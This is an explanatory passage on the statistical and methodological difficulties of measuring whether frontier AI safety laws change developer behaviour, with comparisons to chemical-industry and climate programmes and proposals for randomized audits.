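To measure a law's effect, researchers have to estimate what companies would have done without it. They usually compare companies that the law covers with similar companies that it does not, before and after it takes effect. The studies of chemical certification did this with hundreds of plants. By early December 2026, nobody had published such a study of a frontier AI law, and the first ones are likely to be inconclusive for several reasons.

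There are so few companies that a law can appear effective by chance. Suppose a law covers six of 12 developers, and nine of the 12 improve their safeguards for reasons unrelated to it. About one time in 11, those nine will include all six covered developers. Every covered developer would then have improved, compared with only half of the others, even though the law had no effect.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened its monitoring and paused some training within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, its own finding about Astra, and the start of the Commission's power to impose fines. The dates alone cannot show which of these events led to the changes.

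Companies that a law does not cover make a poor comparison group. Those below the revenue threshold differ from those above it in size, customers and the models they can afford to train. A state law can also change behaviour everywhere, because developers sell the same models in many countries and are unlikely to run one set of safeguards for California and another for Texas. Responsible Care may also have affected companies outside the programme. King and Lenox found that non-members began to improve faster after it started, perhaps because it drew attention to them.

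Voluntary commitments are also harder to evaluate because companies choose whether to make them. To address this problem in a study of two US climate programmes, Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih used confidential census data to build a comparison group of manufacturers. For one of the programmes, they found an effect that lasted only a year or two, according to Coglianese and Nash. It would be hard to build a similar comparison group for frontier AI, because there are not thousands of companies that could have trained a frontier model.

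Even with enough companies to compare, researchers would lack a clear outcome to measure. Catastrophes are too rare to compare, and a duty to report incidents would itself raise the recorded number. Companies may also change their behaviour before a law takes effect, and a comparison starting on that date would then underestimate the law's impact.

Some narrower questions are easier to answer. New York's law has not taken effect and Illinois' audits have not begun, so researchers can still record what developers do beforehand, including how long they take to report incidents. An authority could also choose at random which models receive a more thorough audit, then compare how many faults the two kinds of audit find. This would require many models, but they could come from a few companies. The comparison could show whether a more thorough audit finds problems that an ordinary one misses, though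 not whether the law prevented a catastrophe.
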